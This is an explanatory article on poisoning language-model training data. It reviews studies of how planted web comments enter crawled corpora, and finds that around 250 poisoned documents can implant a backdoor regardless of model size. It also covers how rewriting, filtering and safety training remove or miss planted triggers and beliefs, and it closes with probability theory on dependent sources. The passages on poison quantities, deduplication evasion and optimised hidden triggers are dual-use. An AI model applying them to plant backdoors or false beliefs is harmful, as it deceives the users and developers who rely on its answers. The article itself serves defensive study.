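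An attacker could pay to show text in advertisements on thousands of sites without each owner approving it, but Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders. Common Crawl saves a page as the server first sends it, before a browser runs the scripts that fetch the advertisements.

The researchers then loaded 10,000 of the pages in a full browser. Most ad slots now filled, but about three quarters of them showed the advertisement in a separate frame, whose contents do not become part of the main page's text. Another 5.6% put text on the page itself, but all the examples the researchers inspected were links generated by Google or stray program code, neither written by advertisers. The study left out sponsored articles, which a crawler would presumably treat like any other article.

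Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this on pages containing several kinds of poison, using GPT-4o-mini to rewrite each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Strings of random characters, meant to teach a model to answer a trigger with gibberish, survived in only 1.2% of documents. With poison meant to produce harmful answers, the trigger survived in 6.7% of documents, but the harmful content survived in 70%. Plain claims that one company or product was better than another survived in 65.3%.

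Rewriting therefore seems to be a fairly good defence against backdoors, which usually depend on an exact trigger, but a weak one against belief manipulation. It may even help a false claim that survives, because it puts the claim in more encyclopedic prose. The new wording also makes copies of the claim harder for deduplication software to match. The test covered only one model and one set of instructions, and a rewriting system that also checked facts might remove more.

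### Defences for crawled pages

Hashes and delayed snapshots are of little use for ordinary web pages. The NSA points out that a crawled page has no approved original to compare it with and no trusted curator looking for malicious edits. The agency advises organisations that cannot check such data properly to avoid it until better safeguards exist. A hospital building a small specialised model can realistically follow that advice, but a company that needs trillions of words hardly can.

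Graf and colleagues suggest handling comments separately from the rest of the page. The simplest way is to delete them all during extraction, which would bring the inclusion probability for planted comments close to zero. It would also delete corrections and first-hand advice that may not appear anywhere else. A separate quality filter for comments would keep more of this material, and a planted comment would no longer benefit from being scored with the good article above it. A fluent false comment could still pass, as a fluent false article can.

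They also suggest comparing copies of the same page from different crawls and treating newly added comments as riskier. A product recommendation that appears in 2026 under an article from 2019 would stand out. So would a genuine late comment, which makes the comparison more useful for choosing what to examine than for deciding what to delete. Developers would have to make the comparison before removing duplicates, because a procedure like Dolma 3's, which keeps the newest near-copy, would tend to discard the version without the added comment.

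Website owners can act earlier by requiring accounts, limiting how quickly visitors can post and removing repetitive comments. They have their own reason to do so, since readers dislike spam. The publishing system WordPress runs 85% of the pages with comments that Graf and colleagues counted, so stricter default settings in WordPress could protect a large part of the web.

Developers can also block known sources of poison. Zhang, Jiang and their co-authors recommend watching the forums where people announce such tools, because all three addresses that turned up in Common Crawl had appeared on Reddit. This takes little effort but finds only the sites people post about. The researchers found another 4,353 planted documents on two sites run by a tarpit's developer, which no Reddit post in their data had mentioned. These made up 88.5% of all the planted documents they found in Common Crawl.

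For crawled data, the NSA recommends relying on consensus, for example by trusting an image and its caption only if they appear together on many websites. Carlini and colleagues had proposed the same idea. This check would stop an attacker who controls one lapsed domain, but it would be much less effective against a campaign that posts the same claim on thousands of sites. It would also reject true information that appears on only one site, and accept a miscount that ten newspapers copied from the same agency.

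## How much poisoned text it takes to change a model

Planted text that gets through the filters changes a model only if there is enough of it. Researchers used to measure that amount as a share of the corpus. If an attacker needs 0.1%, poisoning the 5.93-trillion-token Olmo 3 training mix takes about 5.9 billion tokens, or more than 100 million comments as short as those Graf and colleagues planted in their test pages. If the attacker needs a fixed number of documents, the size of the corpus hardly matters. A larger corpus may even help the attacker, because it includes more pages where someone could plant the same few hundred documents.

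### Separating share from count

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and poisoned 0.1% of the training tokens. Some models received a backdoor to make them produce nonsense, repeat the private text in their prompt, or comply with harmful requests. Others received text meant to change their beliefs, for example to make them prefer one make of printer or claim falsely that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile. After the researchers fine-tuned the models into chatbots, every attack except the harmful-request backdoor still had a measurable effect.

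The researchers also tested their most effective attack, the nonsense backdoor, by reducing the share of poisoned text tenfold each time. It still worked at 0.001%. But every model was trained on 100 billion tokens, and 0.001% of that is a million tokens, so the experiment could not show whether the attack's success depended on the share of poisoned text or the amount.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, varied the size of the corpus and the number of poisoned documents separately. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch. Larger models received more text, at about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a computing budget. The team also trained models of the two smallest sizes on half and double that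 amount. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions, and the team ran every combination three times.

The backdoor again made the model write nonsense after a trigger. The researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how hard a text is to predict, and it is very high for nonsense. When the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text was visibly damaged.

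| Model size (parameters) | Clean training text (tokens) | 250 documents as a share of tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016 |

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at all four model sizes, raising perplexity by more than 200. The share of poison in the largest model's corpus was about one twentieth of that in the smallest model's, yet the backdoor appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents.

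Larger models learn more from each example, which could have hidden a dilution effect from the extra clean text. The runs with half and double the usual text changed the amount of clean text without changing the model. This also made little difference, so dilution seems to be weak for this kind of backdoor.

The two studies' results are fairly close when the poison is counted in tokens. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so about 170,000 tokens failed and 420,000 succeeded. In the earlier study, a million tokens clearly worked and 100,000 did not. The comparison is rough because the two teams wrote their poison differently and the earlier team tested its models after fine-tuning.

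Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with another backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from the halfway point and varied the share of poisoned texts from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned texts the model had trained on. It also made little difference whether the poison came a quarter of the way through Pythia's training, halfway, or at the end.

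### What the figure of 250 leaves open

The figure of 250 poisoned examples comes from tests of one simple behaviour and one way of writing the poison. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complicated behaviour takes more examples. Their largest corpus was about a twentieth the size of the Olmo 3 mix, so applying the result to current commercial models is an extrapolation.

Document length may matter too. A planted comment of 37.5 words is about 50 tokens, so 250 such comments contain far less poisoned text than the 100 documents that failed. The estimate that about 6,300 successful comments could plant a backdoor assumes that short comments work as well as long documents. If the effect depends instead on the total amount of poisoned text, the attacker would need roughly 200,000 comments, over 30 times as many. No experiment described here has tested which assumption is right.

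Other work, including *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), has extended poisoning experiments to agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools.

### Poison in the fine-tuning data

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. When they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000, the number of poisoned examples needed for the trigger to work hardly changed.

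They fitted a formula to these results. If n is the total number of examples and k the number of poisoned ones, then

success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k)

To keep the success rate the same as n grows, 0.86^k × ln n has to stay constant. Going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 multiplies ln n by 5/3, so k has to rise by ln(5/3) ÷ ln(1/0.86), or about 3.4. By this formula, a hundred times more data requires only three or four more poisoned examples. The researchers warn that other formulas would fit the same range of results, so the curve is unreliable for much larger datasets.

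GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, gave a similar result. The German-language backdoor needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

The number of poisoned examples needed does depend on other settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the model. When the researchers cut the learning rate to a sixteenth on the 1,000-example dataset, the number needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark of 12 open models with 1% of their fine-tuning data poisoned, found that the design of the poison, including how often the planted content appeared and how long the output was, affected success more than model size did. In their most vulnerable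 setting, 11 of the 12 models showed the planted behaviour more than 70% of the time, while scores on standard tests fell by at most one percentage point.

### Planted preferences

Because belief manipulation reaches ordinary users, it matters whether a small fixed number of documents is enough for that as well.

Graf and colleagues tested this with three pairs of rivals: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair they wrote 60 short questions with answers favouring one side, planted 40 of them in the training data, and kept the other 20 for testing. They trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with poison making up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. They scored each model by how often it gave a higher probability to the favoured company's version of a sentence than to the same sentence with the names swapped. Models trained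 without poison scored between 52% and 55%, close to an even split.

At 0.1%, the poison raised the score by 19 to 21 points at every size. At 0.001%, the rise grew from 3 points in the smallest model to 11 in the largest. The larger models also received more poison, so the larger rise may not mean they are more easily swayed. Each model was trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so 0.001% was about 26,000 tokens for the smallest model and 520,000 for the largest.

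Converting their shares into token counts gives a better comparison. In each pair of rows below, the amount of poison is similar but its share differs tenfold.

| Poison (tokens, approximate) | Model size (parameters) | Share of corpus (%) | Rise before fine-tuning (points) | Rise after fine-tuning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01 | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 280,000 | 709 million | 0.001 | 11.1 | 1.5 |
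| 600,000 | 150 million | 0.01 | 16.0 | 5.3 |
| 520,000 | 1.3 billion | 0.001 | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01 | 17.6 | 2.7 |
| 6.0 million | 150 million | 0.1 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 5.2 million | 1.3 billion | 0.01 | 18.7 | 3.3 |

Before fine-tuning, the amount of poison predicts the rise fairly well, and its share of the training text adds little. The second pair is an exception, with a gap of about five points in the direction expected from dilution. Model size also differs within each pair, so a larger model's faster learning could be offsetting some of the effect of dilution. Unlike Souly and colleagues, Graf and colleagues did not vary the amount of clean text for a model of fixed size.

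After fine-tuning, the two largest models kept a rise of only 0.9 to 3.3 points, and the smallest kept up to 7.4. The results in the table come from poison formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily spot. When the researchers removed the user and assistant labels so that the text looked more like an ordinary comment, the 1.3-billion-parameter model showed a rise of 18 points before fine-tuning and none afterwards.

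The amounts are also large for a campaign based on comments. The 520,000 tokens behind the 11-point rise in the largest model equal about 10,000 comments in the final corpus. If each comment had a 4% chance of inclusion, someone would have to post around 260,000 of them. Most of the resulting shift would then disappear in fine-tuning.

### Whether competing text protects a belief

The nonsense backdoor may need few documents because its trigger appears nowhere else, so adding clean text doesn't teach the model what should follow it. But a false claim about a known subject appears alongside true ones. For example, a corpus containing the statement that Marseille is the capital of France also contains many sentences naming Paris. If these compete, the number of false statements needed should grow with the number of true ones, and therefore with the size of the corpus, so the share of poisoned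 text would matter for changing a model's beliefs.

Some experiments support this explanation. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on statements about 52 items, such as the fastest animal or the atomic number of gold. Some of the statements were true and the rest gave a plausible wrong answer. With 10% false statements, the models gave the planted answer 5% to 9% of the time. At 50%, they gave it 27% to 33% of the time. The abstract reports a rate above 55% for "moderate" poisoning of 50% to 100%, but in the detailed results the rate passes 55% only when at least 90% of the statements were false. True statements about the same items therefore protected the models considerably, even when they made up only half the text.

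Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained models on false statements about capital cities. For two small Qwen models, the training data included 465 true statements about each chosen country. With 500 false statements added per country, the models still ranked the true capital higher in 15 of 33 cases. With 1,000, they ranked the false capital higher in every case. This fits the idea that true and false statements compete, but the count and the share of false statements rose together, so the result doesn't show which was responsible. The poison was also very dense, making up about a fifth of all training tokens at 500 false statements per country and a third at 1,000.

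Other findings count against the explanation. Churina and colleagues found that common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones. If competing text protected a belief, well-known facts should have been the hardest to overwrite, because the original pretraining data repeated them so often. One of the items that shifted most consistently was the name of the rubber object that hockey players hit, which changed from "puck" to "ball". The false answers to everyday questions are often everyday words, which may make them easier to learn, but the researchers did not test this.

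The token counts from Graf and colleagues don't fit the explanation well either. A model with 709 million parameters trains on about 11 times as much text as one with 65 million, and presumably on about 11 times as many sentences about Citroën and Renault. But the same amount of poison moved both models by about 10 points.

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, planted false medical text in The Pile, a large open corpus. Replacing 0.001% of the tokens was enough to make models produce more harmful medical content, as judged by clinicians who did not know which model had written it. The Pile also contains a great deal of real medical text, and most mentions of the medical terms come from research papers and abstracts in PubMed, a biomedical library, according to the study's supplement. Accurate text on the same subjects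 therefore did not fully protect the models. The 0.001% figure is a share, so on its own it does not show whether a larger corpus would need more poisoned text.

These results can be reconciled if text protects a belief only when it directly contradicts the false claim. Sentences naming Paris as the capital of France contradict the claim that it is Marseille. But most pages about Citroën don't compare its cars with Renault's, so there may be little text to contradict a few thousand planted comparisons, however large the corpus is. That would make new products, obscure people and recent events easier targets than textbook facts. This is only a conjecture, and the results for common facts in Churina and colleagues' experiment still don't fit it. A direct test would repeat Souly and colleagues' design with a false belief, keeping the number of false statements fixed while increasing the amount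 of clean text about the subject.

### A theory with two regimes

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, approach dilution mathematically. They measured general damage rather than the success of a backdoor. For each share of poison ε, they compared a poisoned model with a clean one trained in the same way and recorded how much the perplexity of clean text rose. The rise roughly followed a power law:

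damage ≈ C × ε^a

The exponent a measures how quickly the damage falls as the share of poison shrinks. If the model's parameters shift smoothly as poison is added, calculus gives a = 2, so halving the poison would cut the damage to a quarter. The measured exponents were not whole numbers and varied with model size and training length.

To explain how this could happen, the researchers solved a much simpler problem exactly. In this problem, a program estimates many separate quantities from examples, and each example concerns only one quantity. A few clean examples have extreme values that carry useful information. The program limits the influence of extreme examples, which reduces the harm from poison but also discards some of that information. A number q describes how rare the extreme values are.

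When clean data are scarce, each quantity has only a few clean examples, so a single poisoned example can ruin the estimate. With less poison, fewer quantities are affected, but their estimates are still badly wrong. The exponent in this regime is q/(q + 2). When clean data are ample, every quantity receives some poison, but many clean examples dilute it, and the exponent is 2 − 2/q.

With q = 2, the exponent is 0.5 when clean data is scarce and 1 when it is ample. Suppose that 1% poison causes 10 units of damage in both regimes, and a developer's filters then cut the poison a hundredfold, to 0.01%. The damage falls a hundredfold, to 0.1 units, with ample data but only tenfold, to 1 unit, with scarce data, so the same filter is much less useful when clean examples are few.

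This may explain why competing text could matter a lot for some subjects and little for others. A rare trigger resembles a quantity with no clean examples. But the theory does not model triggers or beliefs, and Halder and colleagues used larger shares of poison than most attack studies. They also describe the link between their simple problem and real language models as a hypothesis.

### What later training removes

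Most people use a model only after further training, so an effect that disappears by then is of little use to an attacker. Pretraining on clean data weakened Souly and colleagues' German-language backdoor only slowly, but in the fine-tuning experiments, 100,000 clean examples nearly eliminated an earlier backdoor.

Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour worked much faster. As a stand-in for safety training, the researchers gave poisoned models German questions with English answers. About 100 examples reduced the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 nearly eliminated it in Pythia. This was an easy case for the defence because the researchers knew which behaviour to correct. Souly and colleagues did not put their 72 pretrained models through realistic safety training, and they say they have not demonstrated a complete attack on a finished assistant.

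Earlier results differ on whether safety training removes a backdoor. Ordinary safety training removed the harmful-request backdoor in the models of Zhang, Rando and colleagues, although the trigger still often made the output break down. The nonsense backdoor survived the same training. In the 2024 experiment *Sleeper Agents*, which Souly and colleagues discuss, backdoors survived safety training more often in larger models, but the researchers had planted them after pretraining. A backdoor's survival probably depends on whether later training covers the planted behaviour. Safety training includes many harmful requests, but a developer has little reason to include an attacker's trigger followed by nonsense.

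The evidence on beliefs also conflicts. Zhang, Rando and colleagues found that planted preferences and false facts survived fine-tuning in models of up to 7 billion parameters, while Graf and colleagues found that little remained at 1.3 billion. Too little poison probably doesn't explain the difference, since Graf and colleagues' largest model received up to 52 million tokens about a single pair of companies. The two teams used different fine-tuning data, and Zhang, Rando and colleagues added a stage that trained models on better and worse answers. Neither team compared the two fine-tuning methods on the same poisoned model.

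Training a poisoned model on clean text about other subjects may do nothing to correct a planted falsehood. Tian and Rizoiu continued training poisoned models on text that left out the affected countries, and the number of answers giving the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on the true capitals restored the correct answers. For a developer who discovers a planted falsehood, adding accurate text about that subject is therefore a better remedy than training for longer.

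Retraining a poisoned model on the truth may still leave damage. Tian and Rizoiu built a game in which a fixed program asks a model seven yes-or-no questions and uses the answers to pick a country's capital from eight cities. In one experiment, they replaced the true statements in the training data with false ones, then trained the model on the truth. The model then preferred the true capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons, but the program picked the right city only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. With a clean model given the same extra training, it picked the right city 88.4% of the time. When the false statements had been added alongside the true ones, which is closer to what happens on the web, the figure after correction was 82.7%.

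The other case used real Facebook posts about the 2019–20 Australian bushfires. The posts falsely claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson in New South Wales. Police had taken legal action against 183 people for a range of fire-related offences and charged 24 of them over fires allegedly lit on purpose. After a small model trained on 100 passages from the posts, 15 of its 36 answers about the fires mentioned arson arrests, compared with one in 36 after neutral training. Only seven of the 15 gave the number 183, so a developer who searched the answers for that number would have missed the other eight.

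Searching the training data for the unwanted behaviour can fail as well. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) made models learn secret responses to secret prompts, although neither appeared in the training text. They used an optimisation program to design other text that had this effect, and that text made up less than 0.005% of the tokens. They intended the method for dataset owners, who could use such a secret to prove that someone had trained on their data. But it could also hide a backdoor from a filter that looks only for the trigger or the harmful output.

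## What a second source adds to the evidence

In the poisoning experiments, the number of times a model was trained on a planted text often determined whether the attack worked. Judging whether a repeated claim is true also requires considering how independent the reports are. Ten newspapers that print one agency reporter's estimate of the size of a march provide no more evidence than her estimate alone. Most real cases fall somewhere between ten separate counts and ten copies, and probability theory can be used to work out how much evidence each further report adds.

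### Independence given the truth

Two good weather forecasters who never speak to each other will still agree on most days, because both are usually right. If sources were independent only when one's report didn't help predict the other's, no two reliable sources would be independent. *Belief Dependence* (Barnett, 2019) gives a definition of independence that avoids this problem.

Suppose that the claim is true. If two sources are independent, learning that one of them has made the claim does not change the probability that the other will. The same must hold if the claim is false. With A and B for the two reports, this means

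P(B | A, true) = P(B | true) and P(B | A, false) = P(B | false)

Statisticians call this conditional independence. It allows two sources to agree only because both tend to get things right. Copying breaks the condition, and so do less obvious connections. In one of Barnett's examples, two students work separately, but their teacher explained some topics well and others badly. If one student gets a question right, it probably concerned a well-taught topic, so the other student is more likely to have got it right too.

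### One report, ten reports and ten copies

Bayes' rule describes how far a report should change someone's confidence in a claim:

odds after the report = odds before × P(report | claim true) / P(report | claim false)

If each source answers a yes-or-no question correctly 65% of the time, whichever answer is true, then it answers yes with probability 0.65 when the correct answer is yes and 0.35 when it is no. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.86, so if the odds start even, a single yes makes them 1.86 to 1, which is a probability of 0.65.

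Each further independent yes multiplies the odds by 1.86. Two agreeing reports give odds of 3.4 to 1 (a probability of 0.78), three give 6.4 to 1 (0.87) and ten give 488 to 1 (0.998). Ten mediocre sources that agree can therefore give near certainty, as long as they are independent.

A perfect copy of a source adds no evidence. Once the original has reported a claim, the copy will report it with probability 1 whether the claim is true or false. The ratio of these two probabilities is 1, so the odds don't change. Even with ten perfect copies, the probability that the claim is true stays at 0.65.

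A second source's agreement adds evidence for a claim only to the extent that the source would have been more likely to disagree if the claim were false. Barnett describes a student who rolls a die, copies his neighbour's answer if it lands on one to five, and writes the opposite if it lands on six. He could have disagreed with her, but the roll doesn't depend on the right answer, so his agreement adds no evidence to hers.

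Independent reports on opposite sides cancel out. If six sources support a claim and five contradict it, the odds that it is true are the same as after a single supporting report. The odds are also the same with 1,000 sources in support and 999 against.

Agreement between sources is stronger evidence when there are many possible wrong answers. Suppose a date of birth has eleven equally likely values, and sources that miss the true one pick evenly among the other ten. One report still gives a 0.65 probability that the reported date is correct, but two matching independent reports give 0.97, compared with 0.78 for the yes-or-no question. The increase is larger because honest mistakes tend to differ from each other. Agreement arranged beforehand shouldn't get this extra weight.

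In *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines someone checking a remembered train time by picturing the timetable. He compares this to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true. *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* gives the principle behind the comparison, that justification "consists in appealing to something independent". A second copy of the paper could reveal a printing fault in the first, but this is evidence only about what the paper printed, not about whether the report is true.

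### Sources that share part of their error

Ten economists forecasting inflation may use different methods but mostly the same official statistics. A mistake in the statistics will push all ten forecasts in the same direction, while the economists' individual mistakes will tend to cancel out.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied how much such a group is worth. Let ρ be the correlation between any two sources' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Then k sources are worth

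n = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent ones. To see why, let σ² be the variance of each source's error, a measure of how widely it spreads. Averaging n independent estimates reduces the variance to σ²/n. Averaging k correlated estimates reduces it only to σ²[1 + (k − 1)ρ]/k. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the formula.

| Correlation between errors (ρ) | Worth of 2 sources | Worth of 10 | Worth of 100 | Upper limit |
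|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

At a correlation of ρ = 0.5, ten sources are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them is equivalent to more than 2. Two sources at ρ = 0.1 provide exactly as much evidence as those ten. Finding one more source with a different basis can therefore add more evidence than finding eight with the same basis as the first. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* similarly concludes that consulting many experts often isn't worthwhile, but adds that the level of agreement between experts differs widely from field to field.

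The formula applies to numerical estimates whose errors average zero, follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution and have the same spread. Every pair of sources must have the same correlation, and the person combining the estimates must know that correlation. Clemen and Winkler thought the normal distribution would often be a reasonable approximation, but data from real expert panels give some reason for caution. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) found that very large errors were much more common than a normal distribution would predict. The experts' central estimates were only modestly dependent on one another, and close agreement within a panel did not predict good performance.

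The formula can also mislead when applied to yes-or-no claims, because the correlation between pairs of sources does not determine how often all the sources are wrong at once. Suppose that ten sources are each right 65% of the time. On half of all questions they all give the answer of one source, and on the rest they work independently. The correlation between any two is then 0.5. Treating them as 1.8 independent reports would give a confidence of 0.755 when all ten say yes, but the correct figure is 0.655, barely more than the 0.65 for a single report. Ten independent sources of this quality would seldom be unanimous, so when all ten agree, it is about 99% likely that they copied.

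### Leaders and followers

Philosophers have argued about the same problem for a layperson choosing between experts. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks whether a novice faced with two rival experts should side with the one more experts support. One of his counterexamples is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, since they always give the same answers, but it would be a mistake to count them as extra support. The same goes for a rumour that someone hears from four people who all accepted it uncritically.

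Goldman makes the argument with Bayes' rule. If X is the guru and Y is a follower, Y's agreement multiplies the odds by

P(Y agrees | X believes it, true) / P(Y agrees | X believes it, false)

A blind follower adopts all of a guru's opinions, whether true or false. A follower who adopts only 80% of them, or 40%, still adds no evidence if the rate is the same for true opinions and false ones. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

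Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. Y may reach the belief without relying on X, for example by witnessing the event or running a separate experiment. Or Y may start from X's reasons, look for objections X never considered, and accept the belief only after answering them.

A small group can therefore outweigh a large one. If three independent sources say no, and a leader and 50 blind followers say yes, the odds are 3.4 to 1 in favour of no, assuming the leader and the three sources are each right 65% of the time. Goldman argues, for example, that a novice who knew how each side forms its beliefs should not side with creationists merely because they outnumbered evolutionary scientists.

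The novice may not know how the experts are connected. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people can assume experts' opinions are independent until they have evidence otherwise. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field so often share influences. His caution seems even more appropriate for web pages, since copying a page takes almost no effort and checking its claims can take hours.

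### Followers who would notice an error

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, accepted that going by the numbers is often a bad idea, but he argued that Goldman's principle is not true in general and offered a qualified defence of counting experts. In 2013 Jennifer Lackey made a related case, which Barnett sets out in detail. She points out that many followers are not blind. They consider whether the leader is reliable, watch for signs of error and compare the claim with what they already know. If such a follower would have noticed a mistake, their agreement adds evidence even though the belief came from the leader.

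A source that copies another can still add substantial evidence if it corrects some of the errors. Suppose a follower copies a source that is right 65% of the time, but catches half of its errors and contradicts it when that happens. The follower always agrees when the source is right, and agrees half the time when the source is wrong. Agreement therefore doubles the odds that the source is right, from 1.86 to 3.7, and raises confidence from 0.65 to 0.79, slightly more than a second independent source with the same accuracy would.

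This follower never rejects a true answer. A follower who rejected 20% of true answers would raise confidence only to 0.75, and one who rejected half would add nothing. Barnett also notes that a copier who checks every answer but never changes any is no better than one who copies without checking.

The table compares pairs of sources. In every row except the one for the checking follower, each source is right 65% of the time.

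| Relation between the two sources | Both right (%) | Both wrong (%) | Confidence when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| One always copies the other | 65 | 35 | 0.65 |
| One copies the other half the time | 53.6 | 23.6 | 0.69 |
| Independent | 42.3 | 12.3 | 0.78 |
| One copies the other but catches half its errors | 65 | 17.5 | 0.79 |
| Never wrong on the same question | 30 | 0 | 1.00 |

Confidence depends on how often the sources are wrong together compared with how often they are right together. The bottom row adapts an example from Barnett in which two people agree less often than independent sources would. Two people can't realistically avoid all shared errors, but they may come close if each is strong where the other is weak. Their agreement is then stronger evidence than agreement between independent sources.

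Some followers check the leader's record rather than the claim itself. Suppose half of all sources are right 80% of the time and the other half 50% of the time, for an average of 65%. A follower who can tell them apart and copies only the good ones raises confidence in a copied claim from 65% to 80%. A hundred followers with the same skill can't raise it further, because they have shown only that the source is good. Nine followers who check the claim itself, each independently catching half the errors, would raise confidence from 65% to 99.9%.

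That calculation assumes that anyone who finds an error reports it. If nine editors consider a story, and all nine check it independently and print it, their agreement is strong evidence. But a reader who knows only that nine editors printed it cannot rule out that another nine found it false and dropped it without saying so. Such rejections often leave no record on the web, so the number of pages that repeat a claim tends to overstate how well it held up when checked.

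Goldman had already allowed that a follower who tests the leader's reasons can add evidence, and Lackey agrees. They still disagree about whether any general principle discounts dependent opinions. Lackey thinks none is needed among people who are equally rational and have the same evidence, because a blind copier isn't behaving rationally and so doesn't belong to that group.

Barnett replies with a case in which nobody copies and everyone is rational. Millions of people judge the sex of a chicken from its walk, all using the same method, which is right 90% of the time and which they never misapply. They all say male. One person uses an equally reliable method based on head movements and says female. An onlooker should consider the two answers equally likely, because the millions would agree with one another whether or not their method had failed on this bird.

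This seems a convincing reason to keep the principle, and it also shows that looking only for copied text would miss some dependence. In a reply to the philosopher Finnur Dellsén, Wright similarly distinguishes deciding for oneself from being statistically independent. People who think for themselves can still make the same mistake for the same reason.

### Juries that see the same evidence

In 1785 the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem that many people have since used to defend majority decisions. If voters answer a yes-or-no question independently, and all have the same chance, above one half, of being right, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, with a probability that approaches 1. When each voter is right 65% of the time, the majority is right 85% of the time in a group of 11 and about 99.9% of the time in a group of 101.

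Votes can fail to be independent even when a secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2021) explains that voters usually share evidence, concepts and circumstances, any of which can lead many of them to the same error.

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, examined how shared evidence affects Condorcet's jury theorem. In one example, the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime. Every juror sees the hair, and adding more jurors will not reveal how it got there. If an observer knew that a defendant was guilty and saw ten jurors vote "not guilty", the observer would conclude that the evidence was misleading and expect the eleventh juror to be wrong too. The votes are therefore independent only once the evidence is taken as given, and knowing the truth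 about the defendant's guilt is not enough to make them so.

In this model, a larger jury corrects individual mistakes in reading the evidence, but not evidence that is itself misleading. As the jury grows, the majority's accuracy therefore approaches the probability that the evidence supports the correct answer. The table assumes that each juror reads the evidence correctly 65% of the time and, in the right-hand column, that the shared evidence is misleading in 10% of cases.

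| Number of jurors | Majority right, independent votes (%) | Majority right, shared evidence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 62 |
| 11 | 85 | 78 |
| 101 | 99.9 | 90 |
| No limit | 100 | 90 |

If guilt and innocence were equally likely at the start, even a unanimous verdict from a very large jury would leave a 10% chance of error. A court that required 95% confidence to convict could never reach it by adding jurors. Dietrich and List prove more generally that some bodies of evidence cannot establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt, however many people examine them.

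In the opinion-leader model that Dietrich and Spiekermann describe, each voter copies a leader with some probability and otherwise votes independently. When the leader is wrong, only voters who don't copy can be right. If voters are right 65% of the time on their own and copy with probability c, then a share of about (1 − c) × 0.65 will be right in a large group. That share exceeds one half only if c is below about 0.23, in which case the majority of a large enough group is almost always right, even when the leader is wrong. If c is higher, the majority repeats the leader's errors, so even with millions of voters it is right only as often as the leader, 65% of the time.

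Condorcet's theorem assumes that voters are independent and that each is more likely to be right than wrong. Considering each possible body of shared evidence separately might restore independence, but some bodies of evidence are misleading, and voters who see them are more often wrong than right. Dietrich and Spiekermann call this a "fundamental tension" between independence and competence. They write that a group of any size "cannot beat the facts", but they still defend the weaker conclusion that larger groups tend to be more reliable, provided that misleading circumstances are less common than helpful ones and the extra members are as competent as the existing ones.

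### Epistemic Sybils

In computer security, a Sybil attack is one in which a single participant pretends to be many, for instance by opening a thousand accounts to win a vote. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, extends the idea from identities to evidence. An epistemic Sybil is a new report that adds no information to the reports already in hand. Bara writes the condition as

I(Θ; Z | R) = 0

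Here Θ is the true answer to the question, R is the set of existing reports, and Z is the new report. The expression on the left, called conditional mutual information, measures how much Z would reduce uncertainty about Θ for someone who already knew R.

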